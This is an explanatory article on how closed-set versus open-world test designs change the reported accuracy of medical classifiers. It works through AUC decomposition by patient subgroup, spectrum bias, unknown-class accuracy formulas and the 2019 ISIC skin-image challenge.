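# Closed-set and open-world evaluation of medical classifiers: how the design of a test changes the accuracy it reports

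## What closed-set and open-world tests of a medical classifier are

A medical classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a recording of brain waves or a list of symptoms, and assigns the patient to one or more conditions from a fixed list, called its classes. Some classifiers have two classes, diseased and not diseased, and others have dozens. Before anyone relies on a classifier, researchers run it on patients whose diagnosis doctors have already established, and report how often it was right. That figure depends on both the program and the patients the researchers include: which conditions they had, which examinations they had undergone, and how clean their records were.

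In a closed-set test, every patient has a condition on the list of those the classifier can output. An open-set test adds patients whose conditions are not on that list. An open-world test uses patients, examinations and records as they would occur in a clinic.

### Scores, thresholds and the AUC

Developers build a classifier from a training set, a collection of cases with the right answers attached. A procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The test set is a separate collection not used in training. In medicine, all of a patient's images or recordings have to go in the same set, because two from one person resemble each other and a program could do well by recognising the person. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) used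 EEG, the electrical recording of brain activity from the scalp. For the seizure types to be learned, it put 60% of the patients in the training set, used 20% to set thresholds and tested on the remaining 20%.

Most classifiers give each case a score rather than a yes or no. Suppose one gives four patients with a disease the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five patients without it 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To turn these scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the classifier flags three of the four diseased patients, a sensitivity of 75%, and clears four of the five others, a specificity of 80%. At 0.35, it flags all four diseased patients but clears only three of the others, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 60%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical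 axis and one minus specificity on the horizontal.

The area under that curve, the AUC, has a meaning that needs no curve at all. As Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained, it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-diseased one. To count it, pair every diseased patient with every non-diseased one and award a point when the diseased patient scores higher, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise:

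| Diseased patient's score | against 0.7 | against 0.4 | against 0.3 | against 0.2 | against 0.1 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |

That makes 17½ points out of 20, or an AUC of 0.875. A program that scored patients at random would average 0.5. In Hanley and McNeil's own example, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal cases make 2,958 pairs, and the reader earned 2,642 points, for an AUC of 0.893.

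The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the patients. If every score in the table were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.875, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody. In a chest X-ray competition described in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the winning team had a higher average AUC over 30 findings than the third-placed team (0.93 against 0.88), but a lower F1 at the fixed threshold of 0.5 (0.35 against 0.45). F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. Since every pair takes one patient from each group, a change in either group can also move the AUC, even if the program stays the same.

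Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the program gets right, can be high even when the program detects no disease. If 90% of patients are healthy, a program that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers within each class, so the same program scores 50%.

### Known and unknown classes

A known class is a condition that developers trained the classifier to name. An unknown class is a condition that appears in the test or the clinic but was absent from training. The distinction depends on the training data, not on how well medicine understands the disease. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues counted a seizure type as known if at least 12 patients in their archive had it, so absence seizures were an unknown class even though any neurologist is familiar with them.

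In a **closed-set evaluation**, every test case belongs to a known class. An **open-set evaluation** also includes cases from unknown classes, which the classifier should reject while still classifying the known cases correctly. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, write C for the set of known classes and U for a set of unseen ones, so the labels in a closed-set test come from C and those in an open-set test come from C and U together. In an open-set test, the classifier has to give a probability for each known class and a separate score for whether the case belongs to any known class. In the simplest scheme, it answers "unknown" if the separate score falls below a threshold and otherwise names the most likely known class.

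The extra score is there because an ordinary classifier cannot be right about an unknown case. Most neural networks end in a step called softmax, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. A network with the classes pneumonia, heart failure and normal will divide that total among those three even for a patient with a collapsed lung. A closed-set test contains no such patient, so this mistake never appears in its results.

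Classifiers could reject inputs before open-set testing existed, but for a different purpose. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing the two kinds of rejection. A classifier with a traditional "reject option" withholds an answer when it cannot decide between known classes, and its designers still assume that one of those classes is correct. Its rejection might mean "pneumonia or heart failure, too close to call", whereas an open-set rejection would mean "probably neither".

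An **open-world evaluation**, as used below, tests a classifier on patients as they arrive, including those with unknown diseases, with the examinations available and records of any quality. It is broader than an open-set evaluation, which can include unknown diseases but still require complete, clean data from every patient.

"Open-world" has other meanings in machine learning, so readers who see it in a title should check which one applies. The strictest comes from *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014), which requires a system to detect cases from unknown classes, pass them on for labelling (by people, in their version), and then learn the new classes without retraining from scratch. By that standard, rejecting unknown cases is only part of the task, and *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) criticizes an earlier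 paper for using "open-world" in its title without showing how to learn a new class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a general introduction, uses the term more loosely, treating "open set" and "open world" as the same thing.

Dong and colleagues use "open-world" in yet another way. Teams had to identify six findings, including goitre and scoliosis, that were not labelled in the training data. Every test image showed at least one of the six, so "none of these" was never the right answer. The test is hard and useful, but it measures whether a system can name a disease it had no labelled examples of, not whether it can tell that a disease is outside its list.

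The AUC in open-set papers also needs careful reading, because it often measures how well a program separates known cases from unknown ones. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues report a best average AUC of this type of 0.66 for rare seizure types. This figure is not comparable to the 0.93 from the chest X-ray competition, which measures how well a program separates images with a given finding from images without it.

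### From closed worlds to openness

The vocabulary comes from logic. Under the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter formalised for databases in 1978, anything a database does not record as true counts as false. If a hospital's allergy list has no entry for penicillin, the closed-world reading is that the patient is not allergic to it, while the open-world reading is that the patient's allergy status is unknown. A classifier with a fixed list of diseases makes a similar assumption when it treats diseases missing from the list as if they do not occur.

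Geng and colleagues note that face recognition researchers were running open-set tests before anyone had a general theory of them. Face recognition needs such tests because most of the people who pass a camera will not be on its list of enrolled people. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalized open-set recognition in 2013 in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, where they observed that almost all earlier recognition experiments in computer vision had been closed-set. Their example is a program that separates dogs from frogs and birds by drawing a boundary between them. The program labels everything on the dog side of the boundary a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so it labels a raccoon a dog.

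Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √[ 2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes) ]

Target classes are those the program is supposed to identify. In the seizure study, the four known types were both the training and the target classes, and four unknown types brought the number of classes in the test to eight. The test's openness is therefore 1 − √(8 ÷ 12), or about 18%, compared with zero for a closed-set test.

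Geng and colleagues found that the formula can give a negative openness. If developers train on ten classes, want to identify only three of them and test on fifteen, the fraction under the root exceeds one. To prevent this, Geng's group replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes. In most studies these numbers are equal, so both versions give the same openness.

A more serious complaint is that openness depends on the number of diseases but not on how much they look alike. Vaze and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on 1,000 kinds of object with two sets of 1,000 unknown kinds, one chosen to be similar to the known kinds and the other to be dissimilar. Both tests had an openness of 18%, but the AUC for telling known from unknown kinds was five to six points lower on the similar set. When they increased the number of randomly chosen unknown kinds from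 1,000 to 10,000, which raised openness from 18% to 59%, the AUC fell by only about 0.6 points.

Many diseases have similar symptoms. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) describes a symptom checker with 160 common diseases as its known classes. The test added 160 unknown diseases, which its designers picked because their symptoms overlapped with those of the known ones. Melanoma, for example, was an unknown disease similar to actinic keratosis, a known disease in which long exposure to the sun causes a scaly patch. The openness is again 18%, and it would be the same if the unknown diseases had shared no symptoms with the known ones. Openness is a poor guide to how hard a test is because it reflects only how many classes the test leaves out.

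### Other things that can change

An unfamiliar disease is only one of the ways a clinic can differ from a training set. For example, developers might train a classifier at one hospital to tell pneumonia from heart failure using an X-ray and a blood test. If a patient has lung cancer, but the X-ray machine is the same, both tests were done and the record is sound, the only difference is an unknown class. If the patient has pneumonia but is X-rayed on another manufacturer's portable machine, the disease is known but the image looks different, which is a covariate shift. If the machine is the same but nobody drew blood, an input is missing. If both tests were done but the X-ray cuts off the base of the lungs, or the file lists the wrong diagnosis, the record is poor.

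*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change between training and test in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the probability of each diagnosis given the input, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and new categories as independent, so a test can introduce either one without the other. The proportions of the known diseases can also change while everything else stays fixed, which *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) calls prevalence shift.

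These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, lists image quality as a covariate, along with the angle of view, the scanning protocol and the group of patients. By that definition, a slightly blurred X-ray is both a covariate shift and a poor record. A wrong diagnosis in the file is a different problem, because it makes the label wrong without changing the input. Missing inputs can also be hard to notice. In the seizure study, the recordings had no source for two of the electrode channels that the model expected, so the researchers filled those channels with zeros to give every input the same shape.

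In real data these changes also tend to occur together, so it can be hard to tell which one a classifier has responded to. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, separates known classes under altered conditions (such as more smoke in the image) from new classes. But the new classes closest to the training data mostly appear under altered conditions too.

Bakhtiarvand and colleagues removed one seizure type at a time from a program's training data and tested whether the program could detect that type as new. For generalised non-specific seizures, one of their scoring methods reached an AUC of 0.60 on patients who were not in the training set, but only 0.51, close to chance, on patients whose other seizures were. Part of the higher score may therefore have come from detecting a new patient rather than a new seizure type. The difference did not appear for every type, since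 both figures were 0.53 for focal non-specific seizures.

### Hard cases

Most definitions of open-set testing assume one label per case. Scheirer and colleagues, for example, state that a sample is positive or negative, never both. But a patient can have two diseases. If both are known, a multi-label classifier can handle the case by answering yes or no for each condition separately, as in the chest X-ray competition. Patients with one known and one unknown disease are harder to handle, and researchers have tended to exclude them. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues excluded four patients who had both known and unknown seizure types, and Ge and Wang (2021), in *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks*, kept only retinal photographs with a single disease label. A test that includes a patient with both a known and an unknown disease is best treated as open-set.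 A fully correct output would name the known disease and signal that something else is present, which a single-label classifier cannot do.

The training set can also contain unnoticed mixed cases. The chest X-ray organisers describe their six unseen findings as strictly excluded from training, but they used the same training images for both tasks and withheld only the labels. Some of those images may well show an unlabelled curved spine.

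**A known disease at an unseen early stage.** Suppose developers train a classifier on healthy eyes and on eyes with advanced diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, and the test includes eyes with only the first tiny haemorrhages. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* treats a category label as a function of certain attributes of the image, so whether these early cases are a known class depends on how the study defines its labels. If the label is "diabetic retinopathy" at any stage, severity does not alter it and the early cases are known. If the labels separate mild from severe disease and the training set had no mild cases, "mild" is an unknown class. Even under the broad label, the change is not a pure covariate shift, because P(Y|X) also changes. A nearly normal retina always meant "healthy" in training but sometimes means "diseased" in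 the test. It is best to call this a change in case mix, meaning the conditions, severities and proportions that make up the test groups.

Developers can add an "other" category to a classifier by collecting examples of assorted other diseases and training the program to put them in a single class. Geng and colleagues call these diseases "known unknowns". The program has trained on them but cannot name them individually. If the test draws its "other" cases from the same assortment, it is a closed-set test with one extra class. The designers of the symptom checker made their evaluation open-set by training a catch-all class on 160 additional diseases and testing it on 160 different ones. The catch-all class did help. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out that no assortment can cover everything. An "other" category therefore reduces the number of diseases that are unknown to the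 program but cannot eliminate them.

Suppose a patient with glaucoma moves during the photograph and the image is too blurred to read. Glaucoma is a known class, so in an open-set test the correct answer is "glaucoma" and a rejection counts as an error. Ge and Wang's classifier treated some blurry, dark retinal photographs as outliers, and they list such cases among the false negatives. In a clinic, the rejection would have been right, because a usable answer requires a second photograph. The designers of an open-world test have to decide in advance how to score such images, preferably by recording "could not be read" as an outcome separate from both a correct diagnosis and an unknown disease.

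### The three restrictions

The usual test of a medical classifier differs from an open-world evaluation in three ways. It includes only known classes. It requires the same set of examinations for every patient, often by dropping patients who are missing any of them, which leaves what statisticians call a complete-case test set. It also uses curated records, which people have selected, cleaned and labelled beforehand.

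All three can occur in a single sentence of a methods section. For the 30 known findings, Dong and colleagues took 3,020 chest X-rays that showed at least one of the 30 (counting "normal" as one), kept only frontal views, and used images that radiologists had annotated one by one. For a smaller outside test of the six unseen findings, they began with 159 candidate images and kept the 79 on which at least two of three radiologists confirmed the finding. There are good reasons for each choice, since a test with wrong labels measures very little and the discarded images may not have shown the disease.

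A restriction can raise or lower a classifier's measured performance, depending on which cases it removes. Suppose the non-diseased patient who scored 0.7 in the table of nine patients had some other illness. If the researchers leave that patient out, the AUC rises from 0.875 to 0.97. If they leave out the patient who scored 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.84.

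## How the choice of patients changes the AUC

In the table of nine patients, the program lost 2½ points, two of them in comparisons with the non-diseased patient who scored 0.7. It earned two points out of four against that patient, an AUC of 0.5, and 15½ out of 16 against the other four non-diseased patients, an AUC of 0.969. The AUC for the whole table is the average of these two values, weighted by each one's share of the non-diseased patients: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.969 = 0.875.

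The same sum works for any test. Suppose a test has D diseased and N non-diseased patients, and the non-diseased fall into subgroups such as healthy people, people with pneumonia and people with a lung tumour. If subgroup k has nₖ members, it takes part in D × nₖ pairs, and the program earns AUCₖ × D × nₖ points from them. Adding up the points and dividing by the D × N pairs in the whole test makes D cancel:

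AUC = Σ wₖ AUCₖ, where wₖ = nₖ ÷ N

The AUC against a mixed non-diseased group is the average of the AUCs against its subgroups, each weighted by its share of the non-diseased patients. This holds exactly for any distribution of scores.

It also gives the effect of removing subgroup k, which changes the AUC by wₖ ÷ (1 − wₖ) × (AUC − AUCₖ). The AUC rises if the program did worse against that subgroup than it did overall, and falls if it did better, even though the program hasn't changed.

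### A worked example

Suppose a program's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of three groups. Healthy people average 0, people with a look-alike condition average 1.2, and people with the target disease average 2.5. For a random pair, the diseased patient's score minus the other person's also follows a bell curve, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

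AUC = Φ(difference in means ÷ √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. (*Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* gives the version for diseased patients with a different spread σ, which replaces √2 with √(1 + σ²).) Against healthy people the AUC is Φ(2.5 ÷ √2) = 0.96. Against the look-alikes it is Φ(1.3 ÷ √2) = 0.82. The table shows what happens as the mix changes, along with the specificity at a threshold of 1.25, where sensitivity is 89% throughout.

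| Healthy people among the non-diseased | Look-alikes | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.96 | 89% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.92 | 78% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.86 | 63% |
| 0% | 100% | 0.82 | 52% |

A clinic that sees mostly people with symptoms is closer to the third row than to the first. As the AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.86, the share of non-diseased people who get a false alarm at this threshold more than triples, from 11% to 37%.

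### The same X-rays against two sets of controls

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, ran almost exactly this experiment on chest X-rays. They compared 200 images labelled as tuberculosis with 800 images of healthy people, then with 800 images of people with other diseases. Both comparisons used the same tuberculosis images, so only the kind of control changed. They scored the images with four vision-language models, which rate how well an image matches a written description, in this case of a chest X-ray with or without tuberculosis. OpenCLIP is a general-purpose model, and the other three are medical.

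| Model | AUC against healthy | AUC against sick | AUC against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.800 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.742 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.795 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.564 |

The two control groups are the same size, so the last column is the average of the two before it, to within rounding. Replacing healthy controls with sick ones lowers the AUC by 0.075 to 0.306. OpenCLIP's AUC drops least, but only because the model could barely detect tuberculosis to begin with.

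The mix of healthy and sick controls also determines which model has the highest AUC. MedSigLIP clearly leads when the controls are healthy, and CheXficient clearly leads when they are sick. By the identity, the two tie when about 47% of the controls are healthy. In the published test, 50% were healthy, which put MedSigLIP ahead by 0.005, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

A model can rank a small subgroup badly with little effect on its overall AUC. On a second dataset, from two Vietnamese hospitals, MedSigLIP's AUC was 0.829 against all 2,836 images without tuberculosis. It was 0.331 against the 210 of those that showed pneumonia, so the model usually gave a pneumonia image a higher tuberculosis score than a tuberculosis image. Because those 210 images are 7% of the controls, leaving them out would raise the overall AUC only to about 0.87. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that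 the models may respond partly to general abnormality, but they did not test this. Part of the poor ranking could also come from the labels, which record radiologists' impressions without laboratory confirmation, and some patients had several findings.

### Ratio and make-up

The identity does not depend on the ratio of diseased to non-diseased patients. If researchers recruit ten times as many controls from the same source, every wₖ stays the same, and so does the AUC, apart from sampling error.

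Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, checked this on 1,295 patients whose family doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. Ultrasound found a clot in 289 of them. The researchers kept those 289 and drew controls at random from the other 1,006, at ratios from one control per case to four, a hundred times for each ratio. One of the tests was the difference in circumference between the patient's two calves, which had an AUC of 0.69 in the full group. The averages at every ratio were close to the full-group figures, and smaller samples only made the estimates more variable. (Predictive values do depend on the ratio, so for those the researchers had to weight the controls back up to their true number.)

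An AUC may not carry over between places with different rates of disease, such as a hospital and a family practice, because the kinds of patient usually differ too. They did not differ in Biesheuvel's experiment, where the controls were always a random sample of the same suspected patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease that people have when some underlying quantity, such as blood sugar, exceeds a cut-off, and a test that measures the quantity with error. Most mistakes happen near the cut-off. With 20% of people diseased and the quantity spread in a single bell curve, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. With the same prevalence but the population split into two well-separated humps, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. The second population resembles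 that of a study that finds its cases in a hospital and its controls in the community, with few people near the cut-off.

### Subgroups among the diseased

The diseased group can be a mixture as well. If vᵢ is the share of diseased patients in subgroup i, then

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ wⱼ AUCᵢⱼ

where AUCᵢⱼ compares diseased subgroup i with non-diseased subgroup j. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove this by counting pairs, as above, and present it as new. The two-group version already appears in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which builds on cross-group comparisons that Kallus and Zhou described in 2019.

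The overall AUC averages a program's performance across the forms of a disease in the test. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* evaluates a program that looks for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, on electrocardiograms (ECGs). It reports AUCs of 0.85 for 219 patients with one form of the disease, 0.84 for 201 with another and 0.76 for 20 with a hereditary form. Weighted by the number of patients, these average 0.84, the same as the AUC for all 440. The hereditary cases are under 5% of the total, so the program could fail on all of them and the overall AUC would hardly change. But with only 20 patients, the interval around 0.76 runs from 0.63 to 0.89, so the program may do no worse on this form than on the others.

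The researchers in that study knew which patients had which form, but often nobody has recorded the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a program that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. Of these cases, 80% had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

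Most of the diseased group had therefore already been diagnosed and treated. An alert would benefit the other 20%, but the program performed much worse on them, with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the treated patients and 0.87 overall. (The three AUCs cannot all come from the same set of pairs, since 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 is 0.91.) A test set with no treated patients would have given a lower AUC and a better estimate of how well the program works for undiagnosed patients.

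Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder case in a program that detects hip fractures, which had an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98.1% over all 643 fractures but 90% for the 38 subtle ones. Those 38 were 6% of the fractures but accounted for about four of the program's twelve misses. Radiologists are also more likely to want help with a subtle fracture than with an obvious one.

### When a narrower test gives a lower AUC

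Testing a program separately in each subgroup and averaging the results leaves out every pair of patients from different subgroups, and those pairs can be the easy ones.

*Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* describes a model that identifies people with high blood pressure in Chile's national health survey. Its AUC was 0.890 across all participants aged 15 and over, but between 0.74 and 0.76 within each of three age bands. In the full survey, many of the pairs used to calculate the AUC consist of an older person with high blood pressure and a younger person without it, and age alone is enough to rank most of these correctly. There are few such pairs within an age band. A study that enrolled only people over 65 would have reported 0.746 for the same model. That figure is appropriate for a clinic for the elderly, while 0.890 is appropriate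 for screening the whole population.

The AUC can come out too high or too low when patients and controls come from different populations. *The impact of ancestry on performance of type 1 diabetes genetic risk* compares a genetic risk score across five populations. Comparing European-American patients with African-American controls gave an AUC that was 0.13 too high. Comparing patients from Cameroon with Hispanic-American controls gave one that was 0.34 too low, because Hispanic Americans tend to have higher scores than people from Cameroon, whether or not they have diabetes.

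These pairs can even reverse a comparison between two programs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example, restated here with hospitals. Three hospitals each supply a third of the patients, and half the patients at each hospital are diseased. Program A ranks the diseased above the non-diseased perfectly within each hospital, but it scores everyone at the second hospital above everyone at the first, and everyone at the third above everyone at the second. In the pooled test, a third of the pairs come from a single hospital, and A gets them right. In another third, the diseased patient comes from the higher-scoring hospital, and A gets those right too. In the remaining third, the diseased patient comes from the lower-scoring hospital, and A gets those wrong, so its AUC is 0.67. Program B has an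 AUC of 0.71 at every hospital and across them, so it scores higher than A on the pooled test even though A scores higher at every hospital. Testing the hospitals two at a time would not reveal the reversal, because A scores at least 0.75 on any two hospitals.

It is unclear how often such reversals happen in medicine. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 595 pairs of methods that rate how uncertain a language model's answers are, and found 66 pairs in which one method won on all four tasks but lost on some mixture of them. In a smaller study of image classifiers, 15 of 18 comparisons had the same winner in every group of image distortions, and no mixture of the groups reversed any of the 15. A reversal also requires both the mix of diseased patients and the mix of controls to vary. If only the mix of controls changes, a program that has the higher AUC against every control subgroup stays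 ahead in every mix, because each program's overall AUC is an average of its subgroup AUCs, with the same weights for both programs.

### Spectrum bias

Doctors met this problem long before machine learning. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests had proved worthless after early enthusiasm. One reason was that studies had included too narrow a range of diseased and non-diseased patients, which can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Another was that the people who interpreted the test often knew the diagnosis, or the people who made the diagnosis knew the test result. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which doctors had hoped would identify bacterial infections.

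The name "spectrum bias" came later. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because a test's performance naturally varies from one group of patients to another. Their term seems right for the variation itself, but "bias" is still a fair word when someone measures a test's performance on one spectrum of patients and quotes the result for another.

The choice of patients is especially likely to change the AUC when a study recruits people with and without the disease separately, for instance from a cancer ward and a list of blood donors. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call these "two-gate" designs. They think such a design can be useful early on, to find out whether a test works at all, but that a study of clinical performance should resemble a single series of patients as closely as possible.

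*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined how much study design affects reported accuracy, using 218 evaluations of tests from 184 studies. Its measure of accuracy was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, those odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 16. The researchers compared studies of the same test with and without a given design flaw. Studies with a separate control group had a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

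A threefold increase in the diagnostic odds ratio, from 16 to 48, corresponds to a modest rise in sensitivity and specificity, from 80% to 87% each. With bell curves like those in the worked example, the AUC would rise from 0.88 to 0.95, which is enough to make a mediocre test look like a good one.

A larger analysis in 2006, of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, estimated a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9 for the most extreme design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls. But the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. For a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, that range corresponds to reported values of 76% to 96%. The worked example also gives 4.9 at a threshold of 1.25 when healthy people replace the 30/70 mix, but the match is a coincidence.

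The interval is wide because only five of the 487 studies used the design, and they came from two meta-analyses that disagreed. The one on a laboratory assay for a type of bacterial infection showed severe overestimation, while the one on a questionnaire about drinking showed much less. The 4.9 is weak evidence on its own because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it points in the same direction as Lijmer's better-supported 3.0. A further analysis of 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses found no statistically significant average effect of case-control designs, though the effect varied widely between meta-analyses.

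Some ways of choosing patients lower the reported accuracy. In the 2006 analysis, studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that chose patients by their symptoms (ratio 0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9). This may be because doctors don't refer patients who obviously have or obviously don't have the disease, which leaves the difficult cases.

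The identity helps to explain why the average effect is a poor guide to any particular test. The change in AUC depends on how differently the program ranks the patients in the study and those left out, and on how many were left out. Oh and Lopez-Jimenez (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured this for a program that detects severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from an ECG. Using records from 258,607 patients, they trained one version on severe stenosis against no stenosis, leaving out mild and moderate cases. Its AUC was 0.91 when those cases were also left out of the test and 0.86 when they were included, and its specificity fell from 84% to 73%. A second version, trained on the full range, reached only 0.87 on the full range of patients, because the milder cases were harder to tell apart from severe ones.

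In the amyloidosis study, the choice of controls made almost no difference to the AUC. The researchers first used controls who had also had an ultrasound scan of the heart, and whose doctors may therefore have had some reason to examine it. When they switched to people who had only had an ECG, the AUC went from 0.84 to 0.85.

### Accuracy when some conditions are unknown

So far, every non-diseased patient has belonged to one of the program's classes. If the only classes are "tuberculosis" and "not tuberculosis", a patient with lung cancer belongs in the second, even if the program has never seen lung cancer. Patients with an unfamiliar disease then affect the AUC like any other subgroup of non-diseased patients. But if a program has to name the disease, it has no correct answer for a patient whose disease isn't on its list.

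Let u be the share of test cases that belong to unknown classes, and let a be the program's accuracy on the known classes. If the program cannot reject a case as unknown, its overall accuracy is (1 − u) × a, so better training on the known classes cannot raise it above 1 − u. With 10% unknown cases, a program that is 90% accurate on the known classes scores 81% overall, and one that is perfect on them scores 90%.

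A program that can reject cases can exceed the ceiling, but it also wrongly rejects some known cases. Its accuracy is (1 − u) × a′ + u × r, where u is the share of cases that are unknown, a′ is its accuracy on known cases after those wrong rejections, and r is its recall on unknown cases, meaning the share of them it rejects. With 10% unknown cases, each percentage point lost on the known diseases cancels out nine points of recall on the unknown ones. If rejection lowers accuracy on known cases from 90% to 85%, the program has to reject more than 45% of the unknown cases to improve its overall accuracy. Plain accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong diagnosis may do more harm than an unnecessary referral.

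Balanced accuracy behaves differently because it gives each class the same weight. Suppose a program has a balanced accuracy of b over K known classes, and the testers add all the unknown cases as one more class. If the program still gets the same known cases right, its new balanced accuracy is

(K × b + r) ÷ (K + 1)

If a program cannot reject unknown cases, counting them as one extra class lowers its balanced accuracy from 90% to 60% when there are two known classes, but only to 86% when there are twenty. The size of the drop does not depend on the number of unknown cases. If they make up 1% of the test, plain accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, while balanced accuracy in the two-class test still falls by thirty.

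The result also depends on how the testers group the unknown diseases. Suppose a program has four known classes, a balanced accuracy of 80% and no way to reject, and the testers add four unknown diseases. Its balanced accuracy falls to 64% if they count as a single class and to 40% if each counts separately. Part of any such fall comes from the longer list of classes, since random guessing scores 1 ÷ K with K classes and 1 ÷ (K + 1) with K + 1. Adding a single unknown class changes balanced accuracy by (r − b) ÷ (K + 1), where r is the share of unknown cases the program rejects and b is its balanced accuracy on the known classes. A program that rejects unknown diseases more reliably than it tells the known ones apart will therefore score higher on the open-set test than on the closed-set one.

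## Diseases the classifier was never trained on

The formulas for accuracy with unknown classes include the share of unknown cases that a program rejects, which can only be measured by experiment. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive of skin images, held a competition that measured this share for 129 programs.

### The 2019 skin-image challenge

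*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that used images from dermatoscopes, magnifying instruments that suppress reflections from the skin. Teams received 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona in eight classes: three cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), moles, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. The 8,238 test images also included a ninth group of conditions absent from the training images, such as scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and harmless patches of darker or paler skin. Teams knew that this group existed, and their programs could answer "none of the eight", but they had no labelled examples of it. The organisers ranked the programs of the 64 teams by balanced accuracy over all nine groups.

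The best program reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the Vienna images, which an earlier challenge had used as a benchmark. It reached 58.8% on the Barcelona images, which the organisers had collected to be closer to clinical practice.

On average, the programs recognised only 6% of the images in the ninth group as belonging to none of the eight classes. The 25 best programs averaged 11%, and the winner managed 1.6%. Guessing at random among nine answers would also give 11%, but the top 25's "none of the eight" answers were still somewhat informative, because they gave that answer for 11% of the unknown images and only about 5% of the known ones (averaged over the eight classes).

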